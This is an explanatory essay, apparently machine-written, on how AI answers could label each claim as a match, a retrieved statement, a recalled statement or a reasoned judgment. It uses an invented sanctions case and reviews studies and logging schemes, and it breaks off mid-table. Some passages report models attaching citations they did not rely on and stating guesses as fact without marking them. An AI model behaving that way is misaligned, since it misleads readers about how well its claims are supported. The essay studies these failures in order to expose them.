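# How AI outputs should mark the difference between a pattern match and a judgment

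## What separates a match, a retrieved statement and a judgment

An AI system can answer a question by searching files for a word, repeating a passage from a document, writing something its training made likely, or working out an answer from evidence. The reader usually sees only the finished sentence, which tends to sound equally confident whichever method produced it. An origin label is a mark on a claim that tells the reader how the system arrived at it. People need such labels wherever they act on what software finds, for instance when a bank checks customers against a sanctions list or an official searches grant proposals for particular words. Labelling is difficult because the boundaries between the categories are not always clear, and because some writers doubt that a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word) ever does more than match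 patterns.

Take an invented case. A user asks whether the shipping firm Halden Marine is under sanctions. The system can search the minutes of a government committee, and only one document bears on the question: the minutes of 14 March, when the committee considered sanctions against the firm and rejected them. The system might return any of these:

- A string hit: "Halden" and "sanctions" both occur in the minutes of 14 March.
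- A quoted sentence: "The committee considered sanctions against Halden Marine and rejected them."
- A recalled statement, with no document behind it: "Halden Marine has been under sanctions since 2023."
- A reasoned answer: "Halden Marine is probably not under sanctions. The committee rejected them on 14 March, and its later minutes contain no new decision. Other governments keep their own lists, which this search did not cover."

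The string hit shows that two words occur in one file. The search would have returned the same hit if the committee had imposed the sanctions, so the hit doesn't show what the committee decided. How much a hit should raise suspicion, if at all, depends on the base rate, which is the share of true cases in the whole group searched.

The quotation supports more. If the software copied the sentence exactly, the minutes contain it, and a reader who trusts the minutes can believe that this committee rejected sanctions on that date. The reader still has to judge, without the software's help, whether Halden Marine is free of sanctions today.

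The recalled statement answers the question more directly than anything else on the list, but it is hard to reconcile with the minutes. The model's training data may have included an article about a different Halden, or another government may have acted in 2023. The reader cannot tell, because there is no document to open. Such a statement is little more than a reason to look further.

The reasoned answer is a judgment: a conclusion the system reached by weighing the evidence for and against it. The reader can rely on the conclusion as far as the evidence and the steps support it, and can dispute each step. One of those steps is an inference, a claim that goes beyond what any single source contains. The system inferred "there was no new decision" from "the later minutes contain no new decision", and that step fails if the committee records urgent decisions somewhere else. The word "probably"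 states a likelihood, which is useful only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out true. If a compliance officer releases a payment to Halden Marine based on the answer, the judgment becomes a verdict, a judgment that someone with authority acts on.

A careless summary could turn every item on that list into "There are sanctions concerns around Halden Marine."

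### What the software does in each case

String matching, the simplest operation, compares the characters of the search term with those in a file and reports each place where they agree. Looser versions let a few letters differ, so "Haldan" also produces a hit. The word "rejected" doesn't affect the result, because nobody searched for it.

Similarity search roughly compares meaning. A neural network converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. The software does the same to the query, computes how close the lists are (commonly as the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way) and returns the closest passages. These scores can be imprecise. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) replaced the content words in 150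 passages with nonsense, had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 translate the results back into ordinary English, and scored each translation by its embedding similarity to the original. The translations averaged 0.59 against their originals, but still averaged 0.43 against other passages of the same genre. In the middle of the scale, between about 0.3 and 0.75, a translation with the right gist and many wrong details could score the same as one with the wrong gist and a few right details. A sentence that imposes sanctions on Halden Marine and a sentence that rejects them share a topic and nearly all their words, so both are likely to rank near the top.

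A classifier assigns an input to a category by computing a score, often between 0 and 1, and comparing it with a threshold that somebody chose. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), an audit of nine systems for moderating online content, describes how this works in ShieldGemma, a Google model that checks a text against a written policy. The software asks the model whether the text breaks the policy, computes a score from the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No", and applies a threshold of 0.5. Texts that score 0.51 and 0.98 therefore get the same label. For Perspective, an older scoring tool, Chance and Chang set the threshold at 0.7. Outsiders can see the categories in OpenAI's moderation model but not the threshold.

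String matching, similarity search and classification all produce a match, or hit. A match indicates only that the input resembles a search term, name, pattern or stored example, not what that resemblance implies.

A retrieved statement starts with a match. The software searches for documents, usually by string matching or similarity search, and adds the best passages to the language model's input. The model then quotes or paraphrases them. This has the advantage that the reader can open the document and check the statement, though a paraphrase can still leave out a crucial word such as "rejected".

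In recall, the model writes from what it learned in training, without looking up a document. Recall can also be mixed with other operations. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models from 2024 the homepage text of 2,302 news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining "reliable". The text was supplied, but the standard had to come from training. The models agreed with the human raters at NewsGuard, a company that grades news sites, on 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable outlets. But GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, also labelled a third of NewsGuard's reliable outlets unreliable, and "trump" and "deep state" ranked high among the words the models listed as decisive for an unreliable rating. When such a system writes "this outlet is unreliable", the sentence draws on supplied text, recall and perhaps some keyword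 matching, without showing how much each contributed.

Inference combines statements and assumptions into a new claim. A language model may do this in written steps that a reader can follow, or inside the computation that produces the next word, which the reader can't see.

### Use and mention

The Halden hit misleads because a word can appear in a sentence that does not assert what the word suggests. Philosophers distinguish between using and mentioning words, which covers part of this problem. Using words means asserting something with them, while mentioning them means quoting or discussing them. For example, "Halden Marine owns ships" uses the name, and "'Halden' has six letters" mentions it.

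The best-known test of whether language models can draw the distinction is now dated, but its design is still useful. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tests models on counterspeech, the replies people write to contest hateful or false posts, which often repeat the words they object to. The researchers assembled 1,826 pairs of a post and a reply, some about hate speech and some about vaccine misinformation. The two texts in a pair had on average a run of 3.44 words in common. Each model had to decide, as separate tasks, whether a text used the harmful language or mentioned it, and whether the text was itself hate speech or misinformation. The results below are for GPT-4, the strongest model tested.

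| GPT-4 | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions it classified as uses | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Uses it classified as mentions | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| Counterspeech it flagged as harmful | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| The same, after the prompt taught the distinction | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Harmful posts it caught, before teaching | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| Harmful posts it caught, after teaching | 77.6% | 89.6% |

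Errors on the two tasks were correlated. GPT-4 flagged 15.8 percent of the replies where it had mistaken mention for use, compared with 4.5 percent of those where it had got the distinction right. Quotation marks usually signal a mention, but GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25 percent of the misinformation replies that contained them and about 10 percent of those that did not. The researchers suspect that people quote word for word when the words are especially harsh. The number of replies with quotation marks looks small, so the exact gap may not be reliable, but the result is discouraging for anyone who plans to mark where a statement came from with punctuation alone.

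The prompt taught the models by defining use and mention, giving a few worked examples and instructing them to reason step by step. The definition alone or the examples alone helped less. GPT-4 lost little of its ability to catch real misinformation, as the last two rows show, but the weaker GPT-3.5 lost more than a quarter.

Later tests give mixed results. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on one criterion at a time. A criterion about surface wording told them to excuse mild, joking, incidental or quoted words unless these were severe, repeated or dominant. On a large set of online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the criterion's labels 57 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 63 percent. Most of their errors were false alarms. When the criterion was the commenter's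 harmful intent, the same two models found only 25 and 33 percent of the cases. They responded to the wording rather than the purpose. Some of these errors may come from the labels, which the researchers derived from another model's scores. In a check of 200 examples, the majority of five human annotators agreed with the wording labels 82 percent of the time. On OpenAI's own dataset, both models reached 86 percent under the wording criterion.

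Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, ran something closer to a controlled experiment in Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English common online. They wrote pairs of sentences with the same slur and the same target, one abusive and the other condemning the abuse, and credited a model only if it got both right. On the slur-bearing sentences, the rule "slur present, therefore abusive" scores exactly 50 percent, which is chance, and it fails in the same way as the Halden string hit. The best of five simple trained classifiers labelled 93 percent of the sentences correctly but only 82 percent of the pairs. A frontier language model got everything right, but it had helped to write the test, so Yadav and Bhardwaj treat its score as a ceiling. Oddly, their standard example of "use" translates as "She was called [slur]", which by the philosophers' definition looks like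 a report of somebody else's words.

A definition in the prompt does not always help as much as it did for GPT-4. Chance and Chang tried it on 300 posts containing slurs, some hateful and some friendly uses by members of the insulted group who have reclaimed the word. Explicit definitions changed how the models justified their decisions more than they changed the decisions. Reclaimed slurs are used rather than mentioned, so this is a related and perhaps harder problem. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) covers another related problem, in which models asked whether a user believes a claim check whether the claim is true instead. None of these tests gives a clean error rate for the strongest current models, but they make it hard to defend the assumption that the problem went away with GPT-4.

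In the Halden minutes, the committee's secretary used the word "sanctions" in its ordinary sense and recorded that there would be none, so the minutes are also not quite a case of mention. Gligorić and colleagues separate use and mention from factuality, which is whether a speaker is committed to the truth of what the words describe. A system could sort every quotation correctly and still report Halden Marine as a sanctioned firm. To avoid that error, it has to track what the sentence commits its author to.

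### Whether a language model does anything but match patterns

One objection is that if a language model produces every sentence by extending patterns in text, its "judgment" about Halden Marine is also a pattern match, only better written. A label that separates the two would then describe a difference that does not exist.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a human judgment as a commitment about the world by someone with values and something to lose. It describes a model's judgment as a probability distribution over the next word, which the model can defend only by generating more plausible text. Barnes (2026), a retired CIA officer who trained analysts, reaches a similar conclusion on more practical grounds in *Language Machines*, a review of Leif Weatherby's book of the same name. The review appeared in the CIA's journal *Studies in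 Intelligence* but gives Barnes's own views, not the government's. It describes language models as "sophisticated pattern matching with no ability to explain their reasoning". Barnes argues that engineers can measure which parts of the input a model weighted most heavily but cannot fully explain why. Sherman Kent, the founding figure of American intelligence analysis, wanted an audit trail for every judgment. Barnes would therefore let analysts use models to generate hypotheses and challenge assumptions, but never for final estimates.

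Two months earlier, in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) had objected to the word "merely" in "merely matching patterns". Their evidence is the nonsense-word test described above. Given "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" inside a paragraph of similar gibberish, a model answered "He dragged a spare chair"; the original was "He dragged a second chair". No database contains the nonsense sentence, so the model cannot have looked it up. They conclude that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence and that people rely on it too. For example, adults who can define an even number still sometimes mistake 798 for an odd number. University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and 'memories'* describes a similar result, in which GPT-J, a model from 2021, extended a common English word pattern by analogy with stored examples, much as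 people do.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks "pattern matching" can't achieve much. If the phrase disqualified a model's conclusions, it would disqualify many human ones too. But it doesn't answer Barnes's complaint about the missing audit trail, since a powerful process can still leave no trail. One of Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas's examples shows this. On the day a football report appeared, they replaced its content words with nonsense and gave it to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model did remarkably well to restore "88 receptions for 884 yards" and a one-year deal for $12 million, but it also turned the Steelers into the Giants, and "relative mediocrity" into "steady growth". The numerals were in the input, "receptions" was a sound inference, and "Giants" was a guess. The model left a blank for the player's name but gave the team's name without marking it as uncertain.

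A better reply to the objection is that an origin label describes what supports a claim, whatever kind of mind or machine produced it. A reader can check the string hit by opening the file, and the quotation by comparing it with the minutes. The reasoned answer takes longer to check because the reader has to work out whether the conclusion follows, but the material needed to do so is there. The recalled statement comes with no support to check. These differences would remain even if every word came from next-word prediction.

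The reply is convincing for sums and for anything else that the support on the page can settle. It is weaker for judgments that involve weighing. When a system reports that three considerations on one side outweigh two on the other, the reader can inspect the considerations but has to take the weighing partly on trust. It then matters again what sort of process did the weighing and whether the stated reasons played any part in it. There is some evidence that they may not have. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) broke models' predictions in legal cases into the contributions of different combinations of words. More than half of these were unreasonable or plainly wrong as grounds for the decision, even though the models predicted correctly. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court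 of Human Rights, the quality of a model's written reasoning was almost no guide to whether its prediction matched the court's ruling. That second result needs some caution, because the scores may have varied too little to predict much. The human graders nearly always agreed with one another, yet their agreement beyond chance was very low, which usually means that most of the scores were alike.

The reply is also hard to apply when recall has to be distinguished from inference. In Lupyan and Yang's experiment, the model recovered a passage from *Great Expectations*, which it had certainly seen in training, with a similarity of 0.99. It recovered an unpublished student essay, which it cannot have seen, with a similarity of 0.92. The two results look much the same, although the model probably remembered the novel and must have reconstructed the essay. Lupyan and Yang say they have "only the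 vaguest outlines" of the mechanism, and *Speaking of Language* (2026) lists it as an open question whether even use and mention correspond to anything identifiable inside a model. Software can record that the model opened no document before it wrote "Halden Marine has been under sanctions since 2023," but a search log can't show whether the model remembered that or inferred it.

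## Choosing which kinds of claim to label

Anyone labeling the Halden Marine answers first has to decide which labels to use. US intelligence agencies faced a similar problem before ChatGPT, because their analysts write reports that mix intercepted messages, guesses and conclusions. Their rule is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), usually cited as ICD 203.

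Under the third of the nine tradecraft standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, analysts should "clearly distinguish statements that convey underlying intelligence information" from statements "that convey assumptions or judgments". Assumptions are "suppositions used to frame or support an argument", and judgments are "conclusions based on underlying intelligence information, analysis, and assumptions". Analysts should state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information, and explain how the judgment would be affected if the assumption were wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators, which are observations that would change the judgment.

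This wording appears to be current. ODNI's *Objectivity*, an archived summary page, dates the standards to 2007 and their revision to January 2015. Later technical amendments required annual training and made the ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints about bias, more independent, but their cover pages mention no change to the third standard. The archived official list, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes ICD 203, with a notice that intelligence policies are under review. FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, the Federation of American Scientists' list, shows no replacement. Agencies also still invoke the standards. In February the CIA (2026) announced that its director had ordered 19 intelligence products retracted or substantively revised because they failed to meet tradecraft standards and were not politically independent.

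The third standard suits the reasoned answer about Halden Marine well. "The committee rejected them on 14 March" is underlying information, and "Halden Marine is probably not under sanctions" is a judgment. The answer also rests on an unstated assumption that the committee records every decision in its minutes. An analyst following the standard would state that assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false. An entry on another government's sanctions list would be an indicator.

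The standard is less useful for the other outputs. The string hit and the quotation both count as underlying information, although the hit doesn't show what the committee decided. The recalled statement, "Halden Marine has been under sanctions since 2023", doesn't fit naturally into any category, because no document conveys it and no visible argument uses it as an assumption or reaches it as a conclusion. ODNI wrote the standard for human analysts, who can usually tell whether they read something or worked it out, whereas a language model's users usually can't tell which the model did.

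### Comparing a claim with its documents

Many automated checks of AI answers use a simpler label. They test groundedness, which is whether the documents supplied to the system support a claim, and return "supported" or "unsupported". Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, argue that "supported" covers too many different things. They tried four commercial AI systems on a paragraph from the quarterly report of an invented company, Acme Corporation, which contained the words "Total revenue reached $847.2 million". They asked for Acme's revenue in the second quarter of 2025 and got these answers:

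- "$847.2 million", the bare figure.
- "Total revenue reached $847.2 million", the figure with its context.
- "Total revenue was over $847 million", a rounded version.
- "Revenue in Q2 2025 was US$ 847.2 million", a paraphrase that fits the question best but assumes that "revenue" means "total revenue".

A two-way check would pass all of them. But a user who wanted revenue from ordinary business, excluding one-off items, might get the wrong number from the paraphrase and see it labeled "supported". A question such as "Is Acme doing well?" makes the problem worse, because the system has to decide which facts count as evidence and what "well" means, and the report doesn't specify either.

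A two-way check could favour the worse of two sentences about Halden Marine. It could pass the careless summary, "There are sanctions concerns around Halden Marine", because the committee did consider sanctions. It could also fail the careful conclusion that the firm is probably not under sanctions, because no document contains that conclusion.

Some schemes distinguish between kinds of failure. AttrScore, as Sarkar and colleagues describe it, sorts statements into attributable, extrapolated (going beyond the source) and contradicted (conflicting with the source). This is an improvement because the reader needs to correct a contradicted claim but look for more evidence on an extrapolated one. However, "extrapolated" covers both the reasoned conclusion about Halden Marine and a statement the model made up. The recalled statement about 2023 is also hard to place. It contradicts the minutes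 if it refers to this committee's sanctions, but goes beyond the minutes if it refers to another government's, so two careful annotators could disagree.

Sarkar and colleagues would instead divide the successes by support relation, the way a source backs a claim. Their proposed labels include direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction (the claim must be true if the source is), induction (the source makes the claim likely) and support that depends on further assumptions. Suppose the source is "The cat sat on the mat". Repeating it is quotation. "The cat is able to sit" is a deduction. "An animal sat on the mat" depends on the assumption that a cat is an animal. A reader short of time could skim the quotations and concentrate on checking the assumptions.

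Almost any inference needs some unstated premise, as Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge. Even "The cat is able to sit" assumes that nobody propped the cat up. The label "depends on assumptions" could therefore apply to most claims in the other categories. They suggest starting with a long list of categories and cutting it down by asking whether trained annotators can tell them apart and whether the distinctions help readers. They have not yet run that test.

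The next table shows roughly how each set of labels would handle the Halden Marine outputs.

| Output | ICD 203 | Two-way | Three-way | Support relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Halden" and "sanctions" both occur in the minutes | Information | Supported | Attributable | No obvious fit |
| The committee rejected sanctions (quoted) | Information | Supported | Attributable | Direct quotation |
| Under sanctions since 2023 (recalled) | No obvious fit | Unsupported | Extrapolated or contradicted | None |
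| Probably not under sanctions | Judgment | Depends on the checker | Extrapolated | Depends on assumptions |

No column has a separate label for each of the outputs.

### Turning scores into one label

Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, compute the label instead. Their specification describes a record that accompanies each AI answer, links its claims to evidence and holds a set of scores. Declared confidence is the confidence the system states, while grounded confidence is a figure the software builds from separately recorded components. An ordered list of rules then turns the scores into a label:

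1. Speculative, if the evidence score is below 0.05.
2. Contested, if coherence is below 0.40 and evidence is at least 0.20.
3. Outdated, if freshness is below 0.30.
4. Stable, if grounded confidence is at least 0.65, evidence at least 0.60, coherence at least 0.72 and "attributed mass" at least 0.65.
5. Probable, if evidence is at least 0.35 and declared confidence at least 0.45, or if grounded confidence is at least 0.55.
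6. Uncertain, if none of these applies.

The software stops at the first rule that fits. Suppose the conclusion about Halden Marine scores 0.50 on evidence, 0.80 on coherence, 0.90 on freshness, 0.70 on declared confidence and 0.50 on grounded confidence. The software labels it Probable. If the system then finds a press release that conflicts with the minutes and coherence drops to 0.35, the label becomes Contested. If freshness is also down at 0.20, the label is still Contested, and the reader never learns that the evidence is old.

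Ozturk and Aydiner sensibly require the record to show a missing score as missing, with a reason, and never as zero. The software then skips any condition that needs the missing score. But none of the conditions for Stable involves freshness, so a claim whose freshness nobody could measure can still be labeled Stable, and the label won't show that the score is missing.

The label "Probable" is also doubtful, because a claim can receive it with a declared confidence of only 0.45. Read as a probability, that is less than an even chance, whereas ICD 203's own scale starts "probable" at 55 percent. None of these labels shows whether the system quoted the claim, recalled it or worked it out. Ozturk and Aydiner have specified a test of whether the labels are consistent but have not run it.

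The tests they did run should worry anyone who plans to compute support automatically. They built 105 claims, of which the evidence supported 29, contradicted 64 and did not address 12 ("silent" claims). A contradicted claim usually repeats most of the words in the evidence, so a score based on shared words can rate it highly. That score averaged 0.78 for the supported claims and 0.89 for the contradicted ones. They had decided in advance that a silent claim should outscore a contradicted one in at least 65 percent of pairs, but it did so in 0.8 percent.

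They also wrote a contradiction detector that compares numbers, dates, names and negations. It caught 52 of 59 contradicted claims in a separate constructed set and wrongly flagged 3 of 26 supported ones. The main version, which also looked for claims the evidence did not address, did worse on answers from a live system, where it caught only 33 of 59 invented answers and flagged 46 of 137 clean ones. Both authors belong to the organization that develops the system, which if anything makes the failures more believable. They report that the word-overlap score does not affect the label and that the detector was not connected to the live scores. But the record still gives the word-overlap score the status "measured", which is accurate for the calculation but could easily mislead a reader into thinking that the system had measured whether the evidence supports the claim.

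### Whether the evidence could have settled the claim

A confidence score can be high even when the evidence could not have settled the question. *Knowledization* (Jiao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) separates four properties of a claim that a single score would mix together. The paper works with sensor data, so applying its scheme to documents is only an analogy, but a helpful one.

A claim is identifiable if the system's way of gathering evidence could in principle distinguish a world where the claim is true from one where it is false. Formally, let P(·|x) be the probability distribution of observations when the world is in state x, and let c(x) be the value of the claim in that state. The claim is identifiable if P(·|x) = P(·|x′) always implies c(x) = c(x′). The string search on the Halden minutes cannot identify any claim about what the committee decided. Reading the minutes can identify "this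 committee rejected sanctions" if the minutes are accurate, but it cannot identify "no government has sanctioned Halden Marine", however carefully the system reads.

A claim is supported if the particular observation favours it, attributed if the system has named the source that deserves the credit, and certified if it has passed the required checks. Jiao and colleagues also allow "rejected" and "unresolved" as outcomes. "Rejected" means that the observations cannot establish the claim, not that the claim is false. Someone who saw "rejected" beside "Halden Marine is under sanctions" would almost certainly misread it as "false".

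The separation matters in their experiments. They constructed 7,500 cases in which the sensors could not settle the claim, and in 1,331 of these the individual reading still passed the threshold for support. They designed the test to produce such cases, so the proportion doesn't show how common such cases are elsewhere. When they added outside information that agreed with a claim in another test, the system's belief in the claim rose, but the support from the sensor and the structural check correctly stayed the same.

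It is less clear whether the scheme works outside controlled settings. The system had to propose a claim and link it to the right objects before it could check it, and in a controlled test it did so for 30,749 of 177,760 target claims, or about 17 percent. The studies on natural data did not show that the scheme works in practice either. Documents are harder still, because nobody has a probability distribution over texts such as committee minutes. But we can still ask the question behind "identifiable", which is whether the search would have come out differently if the claim were false.

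### How much text one label should cover

All these schemes must specify how much text a label covers. A label on the whole answer is simplest, but the reasoned answer about Halden Marine contains several kinds of claim: a conclusion, a report of what the committee did on 14 March, a claim about the later minutes, a remark that other governments keep their own lists, and an admission that the search did not cover those lists. The remark about other governments is easy to miss. It is probably true, but it comes from the model's training, so a label such as "based on the minutes" on the whole answer would misdescribe it.

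Ozturk and Aydiner propose labelling each material claim, which they define as a statement whose truth, scope or qualification could reasonably affect what a user understands or does, or how a reviewer assesses the answer. This excludes transitions, restatements of the question and hedges without factual content. For Halden Marine, only the five claims above would be labelled, which seems about right.

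Smaller units, though, can lose context. "The committee rejected them" means little without the sentence that mentions sanctions and the firm. If software extracts "Halden Marine is not under sanctions" and drops "probably", it has made the claim stronger before anyone has checked it. Sarkar and colleagues leave open how finely to divide an answer and how much context each piece must keep. The low success rate in the sensor study is a reason for caution here too, because a later check cannot repair a wrongly extracted claim. Ozturk and Aydiner propose a procedure, not yet carried out, in which software may suggest the divisions and annotators accept, split, merge or reject them.

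A claim may also rest on several passages. "Its later minutes contain no new decision" depends on every set of minutes since 14 March, and none of them contains a sentence that the system could quote, so attaching any one passage would be arbitrary. Sarkar and colleagues mention attaching a set of passages instead, or a structured object that also records where the passages agree and conflict. Such an object might use the source classes in *Knowledization*, where sources can be redundant (either is enough alone), joint (the claim needs both) or conflicting. If the committee's press office had also reported the rejection, the press report and the minutes would be redundant. The conclusion that Halden Marine is probably not under sanctions needs the March minutes and the later ones jointly.

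Mapping all these relations is probably too much work for everyday answers. Attaching every passage the claim needs and marking conflicts separately is more realistic. Ozturk and Aydiner's rubric for human raters works much like this. Raters consider all the evidence for a claim together, score its support as full, partial or none, and record any contradiction separately. They also distinguish claims with no evidence attached from claims whose evidence they could not open, rather than labeling both "unsupported".

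### Origin, support or both

A claim's origin doesn't determine how well it is supported. A model may produce a true claim from its training data that a document would have confirmed if anyone had looked. It may also quote a sentence perfectly that has no bearing on the question.

Citations blur the difference between support and origin. Ozturk and Aydiner cite research in which up to 57 percent of citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model did not rely on the cited passage but attached it afterwards. The passage might still support the claim, so a support label could be right while an origin label that reads "taken from this document" would be wrong. A record of the search doesn't prove that the passage reached the model either. In one of their tests, the search selected the text containing the answer in 221 cases, but the software cut that text from the model's input in 118 of them.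 After a repair, it kept the text every time. Logs and tool receipts can show that a passage reached the model, but showing that the model used it takes an experiment, such as changing a value in the source to see whether the answer changes too. Ozturk and Aydiner tried this in five cases, and the answer changed to match each time.

This is a good reason to label both separately. If a single word covers both, the designer has to decide, for instance, whether a well-supported recollection ranks above a poorly supported inference, and the reader can't undo that decision.

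Sarkar and colleagues make a reasonable case for detailed labels. Readers rarely have time to check every claim, so it helps to show them where the risky steps are, and a bare "supported" may discourage them from asking how a claim is supported. But detailed labels are harder to apply consistently, because five labels make ten pairs that annotators could confuse, while two labels make only one. Three annotators could disagree about the earlier example, "Its later minutes contain no new decision", without any of them making an obvious mistake. One might call it a paraphrase of the minutes as a whole, another might call it a deduction from reading all of them, and a third might point out that it assumes the set is complete.

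Some indirect evidence supports the worry. In work that Ozturk and Aydiner cite, a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored only about 80 percent on the plain question of whether a source supports a statement, though current models presumably do better. Sarkar and colleagues cite a finding that very detailed scoring instructions only slightly improved agreement between AI judges and people. But neither result concerns support relations, so neither shows how consistently annotators or readers would handle them. Until somebody measures agreement between annotators, it seems wiser to start with coarse categories and split one when users can show that they need it.

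### A minimal set

A reasonable minimum is four origin labels: match, retrieved, recalled and inference. This set is a proposal based on the evidence above, not a standard, and a test with real users could show that it is wrong.

The software labels a hit on its own "match". It labels a statement "retrieved" if the statement quotes or paraphrases a passage and a log shows that the passage reached the model. An "inference" must appear with the statements and assumptions it depends on. If an inference weighs the evidence and answers the user's question, the software labels it "judgment" instead of "inference", which adds little work because everyone can see the question. The software labels any other claim "recalled".

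Making "recalled" the default label avoids having to separate memory from hidden inference. Anyone can see whether an answer comes with a document or a chain of reasoning. If it has neither, the reader should treat it the same way whichever process produced it.

A separate support label records whether the attached documents support a claim, contradict it or leave it unsettled. If nobody has compared them, the label is "unchecked". Each judgment also states the assumption that would do most damage if it were false, as ICD 203 recommends. The Halden Marine claims then look like this:

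| Claim | Origin | Support |
|---|---|---|
| "Halden" and "sanctions" both occur in the minutes of 14 March | Match | None needed |
| The committee considered sanctions and rejected them | Retrieved | Supported |
| The later minutes contain no new decision | Inference | Supported, if the system read and attached them all |
| Other governments keep their own lists | Recalled | Unchecked |
| Halden Marine has been under sanctions since 2023 | Recalled | Unsettled |
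| Halden Marine is probably not under sanctions | Judgment | Unsettled |

The claim about 2023 and the final judgment are both unsettled, and only the origin label distinguishes them. The label matters because the reader has to find a source for the recalled claim, but can assess the judgment by going through the reasons and asking whether the committee really records everything in its minutes.

The set does not distinguish deduction from induction, since annotators seem likely to disagree about which is which and most readers would check the same evidence either way. It also merges quotation with paraphrase, which is a real loss because a paraphrase can leave things out. Software can easily recover part of this distinction by comparing characters and allowing quotation marks only where the text is identical. A lawyer checking the wording of a contract would probably want separate labels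 for the two.

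## Recording where each claim came from

The software around the model can log what it searched for, found and passed to the model, and work out each claim's origin label from that log. Alternatively, the system can prompt the model to state where each claim came from. Logging is much more reliable, but it only covers what happens until the text enters the model. After that, developers depend on experiments or on the model's own account, which is often wrong.

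### What the software has to store

A provenance record is a log that the software keeps and the model can't write to. To label the claims in the reasoned answer about Halden Marine, the software would do roughly the following:

1. When the model asks for a search, the runtime (the program that operates tools on the model's behalf) carries it out. The runtime stores the exact query, the collection it searched, the time and whether the search finished.
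2. It stores the text of every result as well as the address.
3. It stores the input that finally went to the model, because other software may cut a passage after the search has found it, as happened in Ozturk and Aydiner's test.
4. After the model answers, the software splits the answer into claims, such as "The committee rejected them on 14 March".
5. It links each claim to the passages or tool results that could support it.
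6. It compares each claim with its passages and assigns the labels.

Storing the query, the results and the input is routine. Splitting the output into claims and linking each claim to its source is harder, because it requires working out which passage a sentence depends on, a task usually given to another language model.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, show how the linking can work. They studied deep research systems, in which several AI agents produce one long report. Searchers summarize web pages, researchers write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the final text. For each sentence, a language model copies out every passage in the agent's input that supports it. Software confirms that the copied passages really occur in the input, and another check asks whether together they support the sentence. The sentence can then fail in four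 ways:

- Hallucination: the input does not support it.
- Uncited input reliance: the input supports it, but only through passages that carried no citation.
- Uncited output: cited passages support it, but the sentence has no citation.
- Insufficient citations: the sentence has citations, but they leave out a source it needs.

If the sentence passes, the method moves to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and repeats the check there, until it finds an error or reaches a raw document. Suppose a researcher agent's note on the Halden minutes changed "rejected" to "postponed" and the orchestrator copied "postponed" into the report. Comparing the report with the minutes would reveal the error, and the stored notes would also show that the researcher agent introduced it.

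The method depends on the document text stored in each system's log. Hirsch and colleagues used this text instead of downloading the documents again, since pages change and some are behind paywalls. They also used the log to discard citations to addresses the system had never retrieved.

The best of the three systems tested was Nvidia's AI-Q, but its citations supported only 58.7 percent of the sentences that needed one. Agents that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9 to 14.9 percent of the items checked, while AI-Q's researcher, which combined several documents, made mistakes in 70.8 percent. Yet the orchestrator introduced 84.7 percent of the errors that survived into AI-Q's final reports, mostly by mishandling citations. A developer who looked only at each agent's error rate would probably have tried to fix the researcher instead of the orchestrator.

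The links are estimates. On 50 sentences, the automatic verdict matched the human one 76 percent of the time. The human annotators sometimes disagreed with one another, so the true error rate is uncertain, but a builder should expect a noticeable share of the links to be wrong even when the log is complete.

A complete log also lists results that the system found but never opened. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) argues that a report can cite every claim correctly and still mislead, because early findings influence later queries and the decision to stop. The paper tests a correction that uses the logged probability of choosing each document and of reaching each round of searching. On questions from systematic reviews, the correction estimated which way the available documents pointed with 9.2 percent less error than a plain average of the documents the agent had read. On runs from a public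 research agent, the reduction was 60.1 percent. Both tests measured error against the average of the available documents, which may itself be wrong. Few systems record selection probabilities, but any system can list the results it didn't open. If the Halden search returned nine sets of minutes and the model read four, someone reading "probably not under sanctions" would want to know that five went unread.

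### Tool receipts

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that carries out most of these steps for AI assistants. The zero-knowledge proofs in the title are cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular output. They can take minutes per query, and they don't address the main problem, since a model can run exactly as designed and still produce a false statement.

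NabaOS sorts claims into classes from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which developed a theory of the valid sources of knowledge from about the second century. Later thinkers added absence to the list of sources. The last column below gives the nearest of the four origin labels for each class.

| Class | Source of the claim | What NabaOS checks | Nearest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pratyakṣa* (perception) | Direct tool output | The claim agrees with the receipt | Match or retrieved |
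| *Anumāna* (inference) | Reasoning from tool output | The premises occur in the receipt | Inference |
| *Upamāna* (comparison) | Analogy | The comparison is valid | Inference |
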